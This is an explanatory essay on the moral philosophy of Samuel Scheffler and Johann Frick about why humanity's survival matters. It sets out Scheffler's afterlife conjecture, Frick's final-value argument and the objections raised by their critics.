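# Johann Frick and Samuel Scheffler on why humanity should survive

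## Why does Scheffler think our values depend on humanity continuing?

The moral philosophers Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick have each tried to explain why human extinction would be a grave loss. Part of the explanation is that a nuclear war or an asteroid strike that ended the species would kill billions of people early. But humanity could also die out without any early deaths, if people lost the ability to have children, and most people find that prospect terrible too. What would be bad about extinction, apart from any early deaths?

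Scheffler, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University, argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people value now depends on other people living after them. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he sorts the reasons for caring about later people into four kinds. Frick instead holds, in his article "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and apart from its usefulness to anyone, and that the fitting response is to preserve it. Neither relies mainly on the familiar additional-lives argument, which holds that humanity's survival makes the world better because many more people will live happy lives. That argument is welfarist, meaning that it ranks outcomes only by how well individual lives go.

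Frick and Scheffler are both looking for pro tanto reasons, which have weight, though other reasons can outweigh them. For instance, a pro tanto reason to keep humanity going would not settle whether any particular couple should have a child.

### The doomsday scenario

Scheffler's argument starts from the idea that valuing something takes more than believing it is valuable. A person can believe that opera is valuable without valuing it. Someone who values a friendship believes it is valuable, but also feels joy or worry depending on how it goes, regards those feelings as warranted, and sees reasons to act on its behalf.

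In *The Afterlife*, the Berkeley lectures that grew into the book, Scheffler (2012) then asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death, and to consider how they would live in the meantime. He admits that any answer is a guess. By "we" he means only people who share his attitudes and who, like him, don't expect a life after death in the religious sense.

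Scheffler thinks the news would dismay most people. Few would dismiss it just because they won't be there to see it, so things other than their own experiences matter to them. Nor would many decide whether to welcome the asteroid by weighing the end of love and creativity against the end of torture and genocide, and he infers that people care about more than getting the best overall result. He traces much of their dismay to conservatism about value, meaning the disposition to preserve the particular things one values, not a political outlook.

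The inference from people's failure to calculate whether the future would hold more good than bad is shaky. Timmerman points out in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* that people may simply assume it would. Scheffler mentions this possibility in a footnote but says only that he finds it implausible. His main argument doesn't need the inference, because it depends on what would happen to people's projects.

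Scheffler uses cancer research as an example. A cure may be decades away, so the asteroid makes it unlikely that anyone will ever find one. Even a cure found tomorrow would be worth far less, because most of the good in a cure comes from sparing large numbers of people over a long time. A researcher who learned of the asteroid would probably see less reason to go to the laboratory, care less how the work went, and come to doubt that it was worth doing.

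Scheffler grants that this is partly a truism, since nobody sensible pursues a goal that cannot be reached. But he points out that the truism doesn't explain why a project stays important to researchers when they expect to die before it is finished, yet would lose its importance if everyone else were going to die too. Researchers already expect to die before the cure arrives, and they still work cheerfully.

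### The infertile world

The asteroid would also kill the researcher's children and friends, and grief for them could explain much of the dismay. People also take comfort in being outlived by somebody who knew them, because it makes the future seem, in Scheffler's phrase, "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers.

To exclude this grief, Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), set in 2021, when nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can expect a normal lifespan, and no identifiable person stands to lose anything by never being born. Scheffler grants that people would mourn the nations and traditions that would end early, but he finds it plausible that the end of humanity itself would distress them too. In the novel, people become apathetic, and the government opens pornography shops to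 keep up their interest in sex.

A novel is weak evidence, and Scheffler claims no special authority for it. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, adds that James's characters hoard goods out of ordinary self-interest, because no younger generation will look after them. In Alfonso Cuarón's 2006 film of the story, the factions keep fighting even after a baby is born. The misery in both versions may have causes other than humanity's lack of a future.

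Scheffler's argument relies on only part of James's picture, however. He assumes what he calls the afterlife conjecture, which is that people facing humanity's imminent end would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and grow emotionally detached from them. The afterlife here is the collective afterlife, his name for the continued life of other people on earth after one's own death.

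The clearest cases are projects like cancer research, such as improving seismic safety, reforming politics, and building things to last. Creative and scholarly work is vulnerable in another way, because its makers have an audience in mind, often a future one. Other activities are partly meant to keep a tradition alive or help a people flourish, which no effort could achieve if humanity were about to end. In the asteroid version, Scheffler expects people to lose much of their wish to have children, and with it the activities involved in raising them.

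Scheffler suggests, more tentatively, that reading a novel, learning physics or eating a fine meal might also lose some of its appeal. People think of such things as parts of a good human life, and they may tacitly picture that life as one link in a chain of generations. He expects some readers to resist this suggestion, but his conjecture does not depend on it.

Some things would clearly still matter. People in severe pain would want relief as much as ever. Friendship would keep much of its importance and might gain some, although friends usually share interests outside the friendship, and they might lose those interests. Games would not become pointless either, because a move such as putting a hotel on a Monopoly square never mattered outside the game. But people might stop playing, because part of the pleasure of a game is relief from things that really matter, and there would be fewer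 of those.

### Would people be right to lose heart?

So far this is a prediction about attitudes. Scheffler separates three claims that someone might make on the strength of it:

- The attitudinal dependency thesis: things matter to people only so long as they are confident that there will be a collective afterlife.
- The evaluative dependency thesis: things are in fact valuable only if there will be one.
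- The justificatory dependency thesis: people are justified in attaching importance to things only if there will be one.

All three theses are meant to apply to a wide range of things, with the exceptions above. The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis, but it indirectly supports the idea that people tacitly *accept* the other two. Scheffler illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose a powerful being offered the demoralised last generation either a real human future or a pill that made them falsely believe in one. Hardly anyone would think these equally good. With the pill, their activities would matter to them again, but they would be making a mistake.

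Scheffler leaves open the possibility that people accept a thesis that is false. He thinks it implausible that cancer research would keep its value in an infertile world, but he is torn about scholarship. A historian who loses faith in a planned study of Bulgarian military history may be mistaken, or may have discovered how much the study's value depends on its place in an ongoing human history.

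Susan Wolf, commenting in the 2013 volume, thinks the error is more likely. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says she thinks the news would disorient people at first, but that they should eventually "snap out of it". They would still have time and reason to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". She and Scheffler differ over Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his own natural death, but Wolf thinks he should do the homework anyway.

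Harry Frankfurt, another commentator in the volume, argues that a painter can find deep satisfaction in a marvellous painting that nobody will be around to admire after doomsday. Roman Altshuler replies in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* that valuing a thing is different from valuing the work of producing it. A philosopher might still think philosophy worthwhile but be unable to face writing any. Altshuler adds that an achievement is incomplete without an audience. This is a fair account of why motivation might fail, so it supports the attitudinal thesis. It is a weaker reply to Wolf, because people can lose the will to do what they still have good reason to do.

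Travis Timmerman examines in more detail how people *ought* to react. He imagines Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests will not discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through the carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will still enjoy the sculpture exactly as much as she expected, so Timmerman thinks she would be misguided to consider it less worth making because the tradition of sculpture will die out.

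Timmerman then argues that the loss of future-oriented projects need not make a life worse overall. The cancer researcher could turn to fighting extreme poverty, or take a well-paid job and give the money to effective charities, and her life might end up at least as valuable as she had reason to expect. It would still be fitting for her to lament what happened. He compares her to a family who study art for years before a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. They go cycling and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than the one they planned, but it still makes sense for them to be sorry about the Louvre. On this view, horror at the infertile world could be partly apt even if nobody's life went worse because of it.

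Timmerman's argument is persuasive for Alice, but he designed her case to have nothing to do with the future, and few projects are like that. His point about compensation applies more widely, but he restricts it to people who have many years left in a world as populous as today's, and he concedes that there would be fewer substitute projects as the population shrank. Compensation would be hardest in the last decades of an infertile world. Timmerman also considers the total value of a life, whereas Scheffler is concerned with which activities would lose their point. Both could be right, and Timmerman describes his conclusions as largely consistent with Scheffler's.

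### The Ponzi objection

Mark Johnston, reviewing the book for Boston Review, thinks the trouble lies deeper. Suppose things matter now only if humanity has a future. Surely, Johnston says, not just any future will do. If our descendants were going to be docile fodder for hungry aliens, that would be as demoralising as no descendants at all. So anyone drawn to the original claim should accept a stronger one: people can lead value-laden lives only if some later people do. (A value-laden life is Scheffler's phrase for a life of wholehearted engagement in activities and relationships one values.)

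The last generation has no successors, so its members do not lead value-laden lives. The generation before them then has no successors who lead such lives, so its members do not either, and so on back to the first generation. Unless humanity lasts for ever, nobody has ever led a value-laden life. Value would work like a Ponzi scheme, in which each payout depends on later investors. Johnston finds this conclusion absurd and rejects the premise that a value-laden life requires successors who also lead such lives. He thinks the joy of eating, talking, making love or listening to music is legitimate even if nobody later validates it.

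Scheffler says in the lectures that people do not need humanity to be immortal, only to survive for a healthy and indefinitely long time after their own deaths. That alone does not answer Johnston, because even if humanity lasts a very long time, it will have a last generation. The better answer is that the afterlife conjecture covers *many* activities, not all. The last people would still have friends and could still relieve one another's pain. If their lives would be poorer but still have some value, the chain of failures would not start with them.

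But Scheffler also makes the stronger claim that, unless humanity has a future, the notion of anything mattering at all loses its "secure place" in human thought. Read literally, this claim is open to Johnston's regress, but the rest of Scheffler's argument does not depend on the claim.

### In what sense do strangers matter more?

Everyone now alive will die before very long, but world leaders don't treat this as a crisis, and few people conclude that their work is pointless. In the infertile world, nobody would die any sooner. The only difference is that certain strangers would never be born. Yet if the conjecture is right, people would regard their situation as a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that it matters more to us that people we do not know come into existence than that we, or those we love, survive.

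Reviewers have tended to repeat Scheffler's claim without its qualification. Amia Srinivasan, in *After the Meteor Strike*, presents it as the view that a human future is what matters most to people. Scheffler is mostly making a narrower claim, that people's ability to go on treating things as important depends more on their confidence that humanity will survive than on their confidence that they themselves will. He does not say that they would generally do more for future strangers than for themselves.

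Scheffler considers two ways of explaining the contrast away. The first is that the infertile world may be terrible only because its people grew up expecting humanity to go on, whereas everyone grows up expecting to die. Scheffler agrees that the shock would matter, but he doubts that people raised from birth as the last generation would be any better off. He thinks they would lack confidence in their activities from the start. Both the objection and this reply are guesses about how such people would feel. The second explanation is that people would simply be afraid of growing old with nobody to look after them. Scheffler replies, convincingly, that a supply of caregiving robots should then let them contemplate the end of humanity as calmly as they now contemplate their own deaths, and he finds that impossible to believe.

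Wolf and Frankfurt raise a subtler version of the worry about self-interest. If the end of humanity would destroy my capacity to care about anything, then I have a selfish reason to hope it does not happen. Johnston reports Scheffler's reply that it matters little whether we call this "egoism". That seems right, because the lectures emphasize how our values depend on humanity's survival rather than any hidden altruism.

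Johnston also objects to "matters more". He argues that a condition of everything else mattering need not itself matter more than the rest, or the Big Bang would matter most of all. Scheffler anticipates something like this with the example of a mineral whose absence from the diet would make people lose interest in life. The mineral's absence would only cause that loss of interest, he replies, whereas people care about humanity's survival in its own right and would see its end as a *reason* why other things no longer mattered as much. This answers the Big Bang example, but it does not show how the survival of strangers ranks against the lives of one's family. To compare the two more evenly, Johnston imagines that everyone you care about is in a prison that will be bombed in an hour. You can save them, but if you do, a doomsday device will wipe out humanity after they have all died natural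 deaths. He works through several refinements of the case and admits that he does not know how he would choose.

Avram Hiller argues that the comparison is structurally fallacious. The two goods at issue are that the present generation lives on indefinitely and that future generations keep arriving indefinitely. People have never had the first, and they do not regard its absence as a catastrophe. They do regard the infertile world as a catastrophe, but that world lacks both goods, so their horror at it cannot show which of the two they value more.

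Hiller illustrates this with a traveller who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. The full basket has a value of 110. Losing the apples reduces its value by 10, to 100. Losing the oranges as well reduces it by another 100, to 0, because the traveller dies. This doesn't show that oranges are worth ten times as much as apples, since losing the oranges first would have made the apples seem worth ten times as much. Each fruit can substitute for the other, so the value of the basket is not the sum of their separate values. Scheffler has not ruled out that personal survival and the survival of humanity are related in the same way.

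Altshuler reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Knowing that they will die does not undermine people's projects, because they chose those projects to fit mortal lives. The proper comparison for the infertile world is a race of immortals who suddenly discover that they are going to die. The discovery would probably distress an immortal who had set out to sail round the universe.

These objections defeat the unqualified ranking of strangers above ourselves, but not the narrower claim, because it concerns people who already know they will die and have arranged their lives accordingly. Altshuler (2020) observes in *The Significance of Future Generations* that Scheffler's dispute with his critics is often about how many projects would keep their value if humanity faced extinction, and how much of it they would keep.

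Scheffler does have one case in which you must choose between your own longer life and humanity's survival. Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, suggested it to him. You can die sooner, with humanity surviving long after you, or live to old age, with humanity perishing when you do. Anyone who picks the earlier death can't be doing so because they dread being the last person on earth. But they are giving up only a few years of one life for the whole human future. Hiller would instead have people choose between humanity's future and indefinitely long life for everyone now living. He suspects that many people, perhaps most, would choose the long life, and he would like philosophers to work with social scientists to find out.

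## Why does Frick think humanity should survive for its own sake?

Scheffler's thought experiments are about how humanity's end would affect people who knew it was coming. Frick looks for a reason to keep humanity going that does not depend on those effects. He first considers and rejects the additional-lives argument.

### The additional-lives argument

Suppose humanity had ended in 1900. The world would have lost everything good in the lives lived since then, as Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, points out. Extinction today could cost far more, because the future could hold so many people. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, lists Derek Parfit, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord among the philosophers who explain the importance of preventing extinction in this way. Their reasoning has three premises:

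1. Other things being equal, the world is better if more happy lives are ever lived.
2. More happy lives will be lived if humanity survives for a long time than if it dies out soon.
3. We have a moral reason to make the world better.

It follows that we have a moral reason to ensure that humanity survives. Frick attacks the first premise.

Many people share the neutrality intuition, the thought that adding a person with a life worth living makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. If a couple could have a happy child but decide not to, their decision may disappoint the grandparents or leave more money for the children they already have. But few people think the world is worse simply because it will contain one fewer happy life. The same should go for adding billions of people over thousands of years, so the intuition conflicts with the view that humanity should survive because more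 happy lives would make the world better.

Defenders of the additional-lives argument know about this intuition and think it is mistaken, so Frick explains why it might be true. In his view, well-being matters because people matter, not the other way round. We want a friend's life to go well because we care about the friend, and we don't value the friend merely as a place where well-being can occur. If that is right, the value of a person's well-being is conditional on that person's existence. Frick compares this to the value of keeping a promise, which is conditional on having made one. People should keep their promises, but they have no reason to make promises just so that the world will contain more kept ones.

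The comparison also fits the common belief that it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be miserable. It is wrong to make a promise you know you will break, but you have no duty to make a promise just because you would keep it. Similarly, the misery a child would suffer counts against having the child, but the happiness a child would enjoy does not count in favour. Philosophers call this the asymmetry, and Frick defended it in his 2014 doctoral thesis.

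The promise is a good example of conditional value, but it does not prove that well-being is valuable in the same way. Someone who thinks happiness is good wherever it occurs will say that it is more like beauty than like promise-keeping. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, instead dispute an assumption they attribute to Frick, that never being born cannot harm anyone and that merely possible people therefore have no claim to be brought into existence.

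### Broome's greediness objection

The philosopher John Broome argues that the neutrality of adding people, if it exists, is implausibly "greedy". Suppose that in outcome A, three people have lifetime well-being of 3, 2 and 5. In outcome C, the third person has 4 instead of 5, and a fourth person exists with a well-being of 4. The third person's loss is bad and adding the fourth person is supposedly neutral, so Broome thinks C should be worse than A.

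People who believe in neutrality have trouble agreeing that C is worse than A. The outcome (3, 2, 5, 1) only adds someone to A, so on their view it is not worse than A. C is better than this outcome, because the fourth person gains three units and the third loses only one. So C cannot be worse than A either, which means that the neutral addition of a fourth person cancels out the harm to the third.

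Frick replies that Broome's own principle conflicts with impartiality. The principle is that a neutral addition should not change the verdict on everyone else's gains and losses. Take D = (3, 4, 4, 2). Compared with A, the second person gains two units, the third loses one, and a fourth person is added at 2. The original three do better overall, so the principle implies that D is better than A. It also implies that C is worse than A, so D must be better than C. But C and D each contain one person at 2, one at 3 and two at 4, so an impartial ranking should treat them as equally good.

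This defeats the principle behind Broome's objection, but greediness remains just as odd. Believers in neutrality still have to accept that a harm may not make the world worse if it comes with the addition of a new person.

### From final value to survival

If extra happy lives do not make the world better in themselves, something else must explain why extinction would be so bad. Frick points out that people value many things for their own sake, such as natural wonders, works of art and cultures. He thinks humanity belongs among them because humans use complex language, think rationally, respond to moral reasons, make and appreciate art and music, acquire scientific knowledge, and have a sense of their own history.

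Frick asks the reader to grant that humanity has final value, without proving it. Most readers probably will, but a strict welfarist will refuse, and Frick has no separate argument that would compel them to accept it. He does argue that if humanity has final value, it should survive.

Frick draws on Scheffler's 2007 article about immigration and culture, where Scheffler asks what it could even mean to value things while seeing no reason to sustain or preserve them. For example, if someone said they valued an ancient forest for its own sake but did not care whether it would still be standing next year, we would doubt that they meant it.

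Frick also cites the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who wrote about cherishing in a 2004 paper on conservatism. A person who cherishes a particular thing wants it to go on existing. They would not let someone destroy it to make room for a slightly more valuable replacement, though they would have to welcome the swap if they cared only about the total value in the world. Mogensen groups Frick with Cohen because Frick regards humanity itself as a proper object of conservatism about value.

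Frick's positive argument starts from the claim that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Valuing something this way normally includes caring that it lasts. Frick concludes that each generation has a pro tanto moral reason to work for humanity's survival.

The word "normally" allows exceptions. Nobody values a firework less because it lasts only seconds, and the guests who admired Timmerman's ice sculpture had no reason to keep it from melting. Frick's argument requires humanity to be more like a culture than a firework. That seems plausible, because much of what he values in humanity, such as science and a sense of history, builds up over many generations.

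### White rhinoceroses and sixteenth-century jazz

*On becoming extinct* (Lenman 2002) poses a more serious challenge, arguing that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when humanity disappears. Two of its examples apply directly to the inference that humanity should survive because it has final value.

For example, people can be glad that there are white rhinoceroses without thinking that each additional one makes the world better. But if having more of them at one time is not better, why would having more of them over time be better? If that question has no answer for rhinoceroses, it is unclear why it would have one for human beings.

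Frick answers that this confuses two ways of responding to value. To *promote* something is to bring about as much of it as possible. But people can also cherish, protect, respect or savour a thing without being committed to wanting more instances of it. Someone who wants to *preserve* the white rhinoceros wants the species to survive, but need not want as many rhinos as possible.

The same distinction separates Frick from defenders of the additional-lives argument. If only the number of happy lives matters, it makes no difference whether trillions of people live all at once, just before extinction, or one generation after another over a very long time. Someone who wants to preserve humanity would strongly prefer the second, because humanity would survive much longer.

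Lenman's other example is jazz. People who love jazz don't think it a great pity that nobody played it in the sixteenth century, so Lenman asks why its absence in some future century would be a loss. Someone who wanted to promote jazz would have to wish that it had started earlier, but someone who wants to preserve it would not, because people can only preserve what already exists. There was no jazz to preserve in the sixteenth century, whereas if nobody plays it in the twenty-fifth, that will be because people let it die. So Frick can care about humanity's future without regretting that humans did not evolve a million years sooner.

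These replies work, but they limit what Frick can say. On his account, people's well-being gives us reasons only once those people exist, and humanity's value does so only once humanity exists. Neither would have given anyone a reason to create human beings in an empty universe. Readers who think an empty universe would be a terrible waste will find his account too weak.

Lenman thinks it is reasonable to care about the species when the concern is local and personal. People want successors who will think about them and their work, much as they want children to whom they can leave something they value. This view is closer to Scheffler's explanation than to Frick's.

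### How can anyone preserve humanity without wanting more humans?

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, thinks the distinction between preserving and promoting faces a problem because humans die, whereas the Great Sphinx of Giza will last if people look after it. She agrees that people can want the Sphinx to last without wanting more Sphinxes. But there can be only one humanity, so she takes Frick to mean individual humans when he says that we can cherish something without wanting more instances of it. In that case, we could respect the value of humans while creating no more of them and letting the species die out. Frick has told her that he does not intend this conclusion.

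Finneron-Burns's comparison of humanity to a forest suggests a solution. To preserve a forest, people have to replace the trees that die, but they don't have to want more forests or as many trees as the land will hold. Preserving humanity likewise requires new people, but not as many as possible. This doesn't conflict with the neutrality intuition, because the reason for having new people comes from the value of humanity, not from the happiness that each of them would add to the world.

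Clifton, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, uses the neutrality intuition to argue against a similar view, on which postponing extinction matters because it keeps rational activity going. He argues that we have reason to make people rational but not to create more people who are rational. This objection is weaker against Frick than against someone who wants as much rational activity as possible, because Frick wants to preserve one particular thing that already exists. But Frick has to explain how that thing is more than a long series of rational people. Otherwise it is hard to see why continuing the series matters when adding any one member is neutral. His answer will depend on what counts as humanity surviving.

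### Fanciullo's continuum

Frick says we have reason to ensure that humanity survives in a flourishing state, not that it "grimly soldiers on" no matter how badly people's lives go. If our descendants' lives were not worth living, that reason would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled".

Because of remarks like these, Fanciullo classes Frick's position as an "additional value" view, on which the value of humanity's future comes partly from how well people's lives go and partly from something else. He also includes Scheffler's 2018 book and an article by Kaczmarek and Beard about what we owe to past people who made sacrifices for the future. Fanciullo finds such views initially attractive but prefers what he calls the welfare aggregation view, on which only the number and quality of lives count, because he doubts that anyone can say how the two kinds of value combine.

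Fanciullo argues from a continuum of possible futures. The first is indefinitely long, and every life in it is barely worth living. He assumes that nearly everyone will think this better than extinction. In each later future, one more life is slightly worse, so that it is barely *not* worth living, until no life is worth living. He expects people who hold additional value views to say that this last future is worse than extinction. Their verdict must therefore change at some point along the continuum, and he asks where.

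On the welfare aggregation view, the future stops being better than extinction at the halfway mark, where the good lives and the bad lives balance. Someone with an additional value view might put the change one life later. But then the supposedly great value of humanity makes up for only one slightly bad life in place of a slightly good one, and Fanciullo wonders why anyone would bother to posit it. If the change comes later still, humanity's value can outweigh some surplus of bad lives, but any particular number seems arbitrary.

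Fanciullo also considers the reply that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Parfit thought Einstein and Bach were imprecisely equal in genius in this way. One more paper would have made Einstein a slightly greater genius, but not a greater one than Bach. The reply only moves the problem, because there must still be a first future on the continuum that is definitely worse than extinction.

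Fanciullo admits that none of this shows that additional value views are false. There may be a fact about where the line falls, even if nobody can find it. He thinks our inability to find it should make us suspicious, but that seems too harsh. Nobody can say exactly how many small lies are acceptable to save a friendship, but we don't conclude that only honesty matters, or only friendship. Anyone who thinks that more than one thing matters will face cases like this.

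Frick could also draw the line at the halfway mark, where half of all future people have lives that are not worth living, without making humanity's final value trivial. Fanciullo suggests that this value would be tiny, assuming that the good lives there make up for the bad ones. Someone who accepts the asymmetry need not agree, because on that view creating happy people is not a good that can be set against the misery of others. The bad lives would then remain a weighty reason against bringing that future about, and if humanity's final value only just made up for them, it would be very large. This reply does not tell us where the line falls.

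In a follow-up article, *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), Fanciullo separates "outright" additional value views from "conditional" ones, on which humanity has its additional value only if some condition holds, such as people's lives being good enough. He now argues that the recent attacks on additional value views cause problems for the outright ones, but that many conditional views avoid these problems entirely, although they face a further challenge.

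Frick's phrase "outweighed or cancelled" leaves open whether bad lives would outweigh the reason to preserve humanity or cancel it. If they outweigh it, the reason still exists, and someone has to say how much misery it could justify. If they cancel it, there is nothing left to weigh against the misery.

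## Where do the two accounts agree, and where do they part?

Frick and Scheffler both conclude that humanity should survive, and neither thinks the point is to have as many happy lives as possible. Both think that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last, an idea Frick takes from Scheffler. Both also want later generations to flourish as well as exist. Fanciullo quotes Scheffler as denying that people are "concerned solely with humanity's bare survival".

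Frick and Scheffler also both reject temporal neutrality, the view that when a good occurs makes no difference to how much it matters. Someone who accepted it would regret the empty ages before humans evolved as much as the empty ages after they die out. Frick doesn't regret the earlier ones, because there was no humanity then to preserve. Scheffler's reason is that people can become attached only to things that exist or have existed. Parents can't love children they haven't conceived in the way they love the children they have.

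### Are Scheffler's reasons self-regarding?

Frick describes the reasons Scheffler offers as "self-regarding". If cancer research would lose its point in a world without a future, then people alive today have a personal stake in humanity's survival. Frick wants a reason that is about humanity rather than about our own stake in its survival.

Scheffler says at the start of the 2012 lectures that the collective afterlife matters to people both "in its own right" and as a condition of other things mattering. In the second lecture he adds that people in an infertile world would still care about humanity's survival even as they lost interest in much else. Their continued concern doesn't prove that they care about survival for its own sake, since someone who wanted a human future only because their own projects depended on it would miss it too.

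Scheffler's 2018 book contains a better argument. *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?* (Meijers and Wolters 2020) reports his observation that people devote their lives to work whose main benefits will come after they die. They would be unlikely to choose such work if they did not already care about the people it will benefit, so their interest in humanity's survival depends on a concern for humanity that came first.

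So the charge is wrong about Scheffler's view as a whole, though it fits one part of it. A mother's reason to rescue her son comes from her love for him, but the reason is about the boy, not about her. In the same way, most of Scheffler's reasons come from us but are not about us. He complains in his 2018 book that readers of *Death and the Afterlife* often took him to be making a point about self-interest. The 2018 book's bibliography lists Frick's article, published the year before.

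### Four kinds of reason

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, argues that some of our strongest reasons to care about humanity's future depend on what we already value and not on a moral duty to promote the good. He distinguishes four kinds:

- Reasons of interest: many activities owe part of their value to a future that the people engaged in them will not see. Medical research is one example. Others are adding to a cultural heritage and thinking imaginatively about what human societies could become.
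- Reasons of love: many people love humanity, and want the chain of generations to continue in conditions that let people flourish.
- Reasons of valuation: people value a great many other things that would end with humanity, such as beautiful singing, hilarious jokes and gestures of kindness. The activity of valuing things would end as well.
- Reasons of reciprocity: later people depend on us for the world they inherit, and we depend on them, because the prospect of their never existing would distress us and drain value from what we do.

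Reasons of reciprocity are the least convincing. When two neighbours water each other's plants, each returns a favour, but future people will do nothing for us. We benefit only from the fact that they will exist. Scheffler thinks the two cases are similar enough that anyone ordinarily moved by reciprocity will be moved here too. Meijers and Wolters reply that people's motives in ordinary cases may be partly moral, whereas Scheffler wants a non-moral reason.

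The other three draw on conservatism about value, an idea that Scheffler takes from G. A. Cohen and revises. Cohen illustrates it with a choice between two improvements. You can add something worth 5 units of value without destroying anything, or add something worth 10 by destroying something worth 5. Someone who wants only to maximize value would be indifferent, because both options add 5 units overall. Cohen thinks it is reasonable to prefer the first.

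Cohen's explanation is that particular valuable things have a claim on us beyond the amount of value they contain. Scheffler, who presented drafts of the book in lectures at Oxford in 2015, focused instead on the people who value them. Someone whose family has owned an antique rug for generations has reasons to look after it that they don't have for other rugs, however fine. Other people can see that the rug is valuable without sharing those reasons. Nobody can be attached in this way to a rug that hasn't been woven yet, so valuing is biased towards what already exists.

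Scheffler can base a concern for the future on a bias towards the present because people are attached to humanity, music, science and family life, none of which can last without new people. They don't have to be attached to their remote descendants. Frick's reason for wanting new people works in a similar way.

### Do these reasons collapse into more familiar ones?

Hilary Greaves, reviewing *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, doubts that Scheffler has found an alternative to the broadly utilitarian account, on which the well-being of future people matters as much as anyone's. She thinks each of his reasons must be a prudential reason, which concerns our own good, an ordinary moral reason, which the utilitarian account already covers, or just the observation that we care about humanity, which is not a reason at all.

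Scheffler rejects the first option, replying that future people don't matter to us *solely* because we have an interest in their survival. Greaves agrees that the option would be unattractive. With the existence of quadrillions of people at stake, she thinks it would be "somewhat grotesque" to dwell on whether we feel better about our own lives as we cycle to work. But she finds Scheffler's reply obscure. As far as she can make sense of it, it leaves reasons of interest with nothing to add, because our reasons now come from our love of humanity or from the fact that future people matter.

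This seems right about reasons of interest, at least if they are meant to show why anyone should care about humanity in the first place. They may still give people who already care an extra reason to act.

The second option is less damaging than Greaves suggests. Loving a friend is a psychological fact about someone, but it also gives them reasons to help that friend which a stranger lacks. Scheffler claims that love of humanity gives people reasons in the same way. Greaves would then ask why anyone should love humanity, and Meijers and Wolters press the same question. They suspect that love is the most basic of Scheffler's four reasons, and they are not certain that anyone can show it is warranted without appealing to moral commitments.

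Scheffler can't avoid judging humanity's worth, because on his theory valuing something includes believing that it is valuable. The judgement need not be moral, just as loving opera doesn't require a moral judgement about it. But he needs something close to Frick's premise that humanity is valuable for its own sake.

This also weakens the last part of Greaves's argument. Even if Scheffler's reasons do rest on the fact that humanity matters, it doesn't follow that they are utilitarian, because Frick's moral reason rests on the same fact and isn't utilitarian. If Scheffler's view turns out to be a moral one, it could as easily be Frick's view as a utilitarian one.

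Greaves shows that the utilitarian account is more flexible than Scheffler allows. Utilitarians can speak of moral reasons without insisting on duties, and they need not think that only sympathy moves people. Scheffler's later work seems less opposed to this account. In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* (2021), he worries that a sense of moral obligation may be too weak to get people to deal with climate change and nuclear weapons, and he offers his reasons as a supplement to it.

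Meijers and Wolters think the supplement may be small. They imagine someone explaining that rich people have non-moral reasons to prevent global poverty. The explanation might be correct, but those reasons would be trivial beside the badness of poverty itself. The comparison works less well for extinction, because everyone agrees that the suffering of poverty's victims matters, whereas no future person would suffer if humanity died out through infertility. Philosophers disagree about whether there would be a weighty moral reason to prevent such an extinction.

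### Are reasons of interest really non-welfarist?

Reasons of interest fit quite easily into a welfarist view, on which only individual well-being counts. If the end of humanity would deprive people now alive of much that makes their lives worth living, a welfarist can count that as a harm to them without counting any happiness unborn people would have had. Meijers and Wolters draw a similar conclusion about justice. If justice requires us to protect one another's ability to live by our own conception of a good life, and that ability depends on a human future, we may owe it to our *contemporaries* to look after later generations.

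Reasons of interest are an alternative to the additional-lives argument, but not to welfarism. Scheffler can say at most that welfare doesn't explain them fully, because people's lives would go worse without future generations only if they cared about something besides how well lives go. Greaves also questions whether their lives would go worse. Given that there will be future people, it may be better to do something for them than to ignore them, but it doesn't follow that our lives are better than they would be if no one were coming after us and we lived accordingly. Scheffler's other reasons, especially love and valuation, are further from welfarism.

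### Would humanity matter if nobody cared?

Frick and Scheffler still disagree about who has the strongest reasons to preserve humanity. Frick thinks humanity's value gives every generation a moral reason to preserve it, whatever that generation cares about. In the chapter *Attachment and Axiology*, Scheffler describes his approach as "predominantly attachment-based", meaning that it relies mainly on reasons people have because they already value something. He accepts that the value of humanity itself also gives everyone attachment-independent reasons, but he thinks these are weaker.

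Meijers and Wolters suspect that these weaker reasons commit Scheffler to the kind of ranking of outcomes he hoped to avoid. A mother can have a reason to save her own child without thinking that this makes the world better than saving someone else's. But if *everyone* has a reason to want humanity to continue and flourish, it is hard to deny that a world where it does is better in at least one respect. Scheffler could accept this without needing a complete theory of how good different populations are.

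The philosopher Jonathan Glover devised a case that separates the two views. He imagined a drug that would make everyone infertile but so happy that they wouldn't mind. No one would die early, and no one would lose heart in the way the afterlife conjecture predicts. Would there be anything wrong with taking the drug?

Frick can say that people would have a reason to refuse a drug that took away their concern for humanity, because the drug wouldn't take away humanity's value. Scheffler can also say this, as long as people haven't taken the drug yet. Their present love for humanity gives them a reason to refuse it, just as a father has a reason to refuse a pill that would kill his son and leave him untroubled by the death.

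The pill in Scheffler's own thought experiment doesn't help him extend his argument, because anyone who takes it is mistaken about a fact, whereas people on Glover's drug know that humanity is ending.

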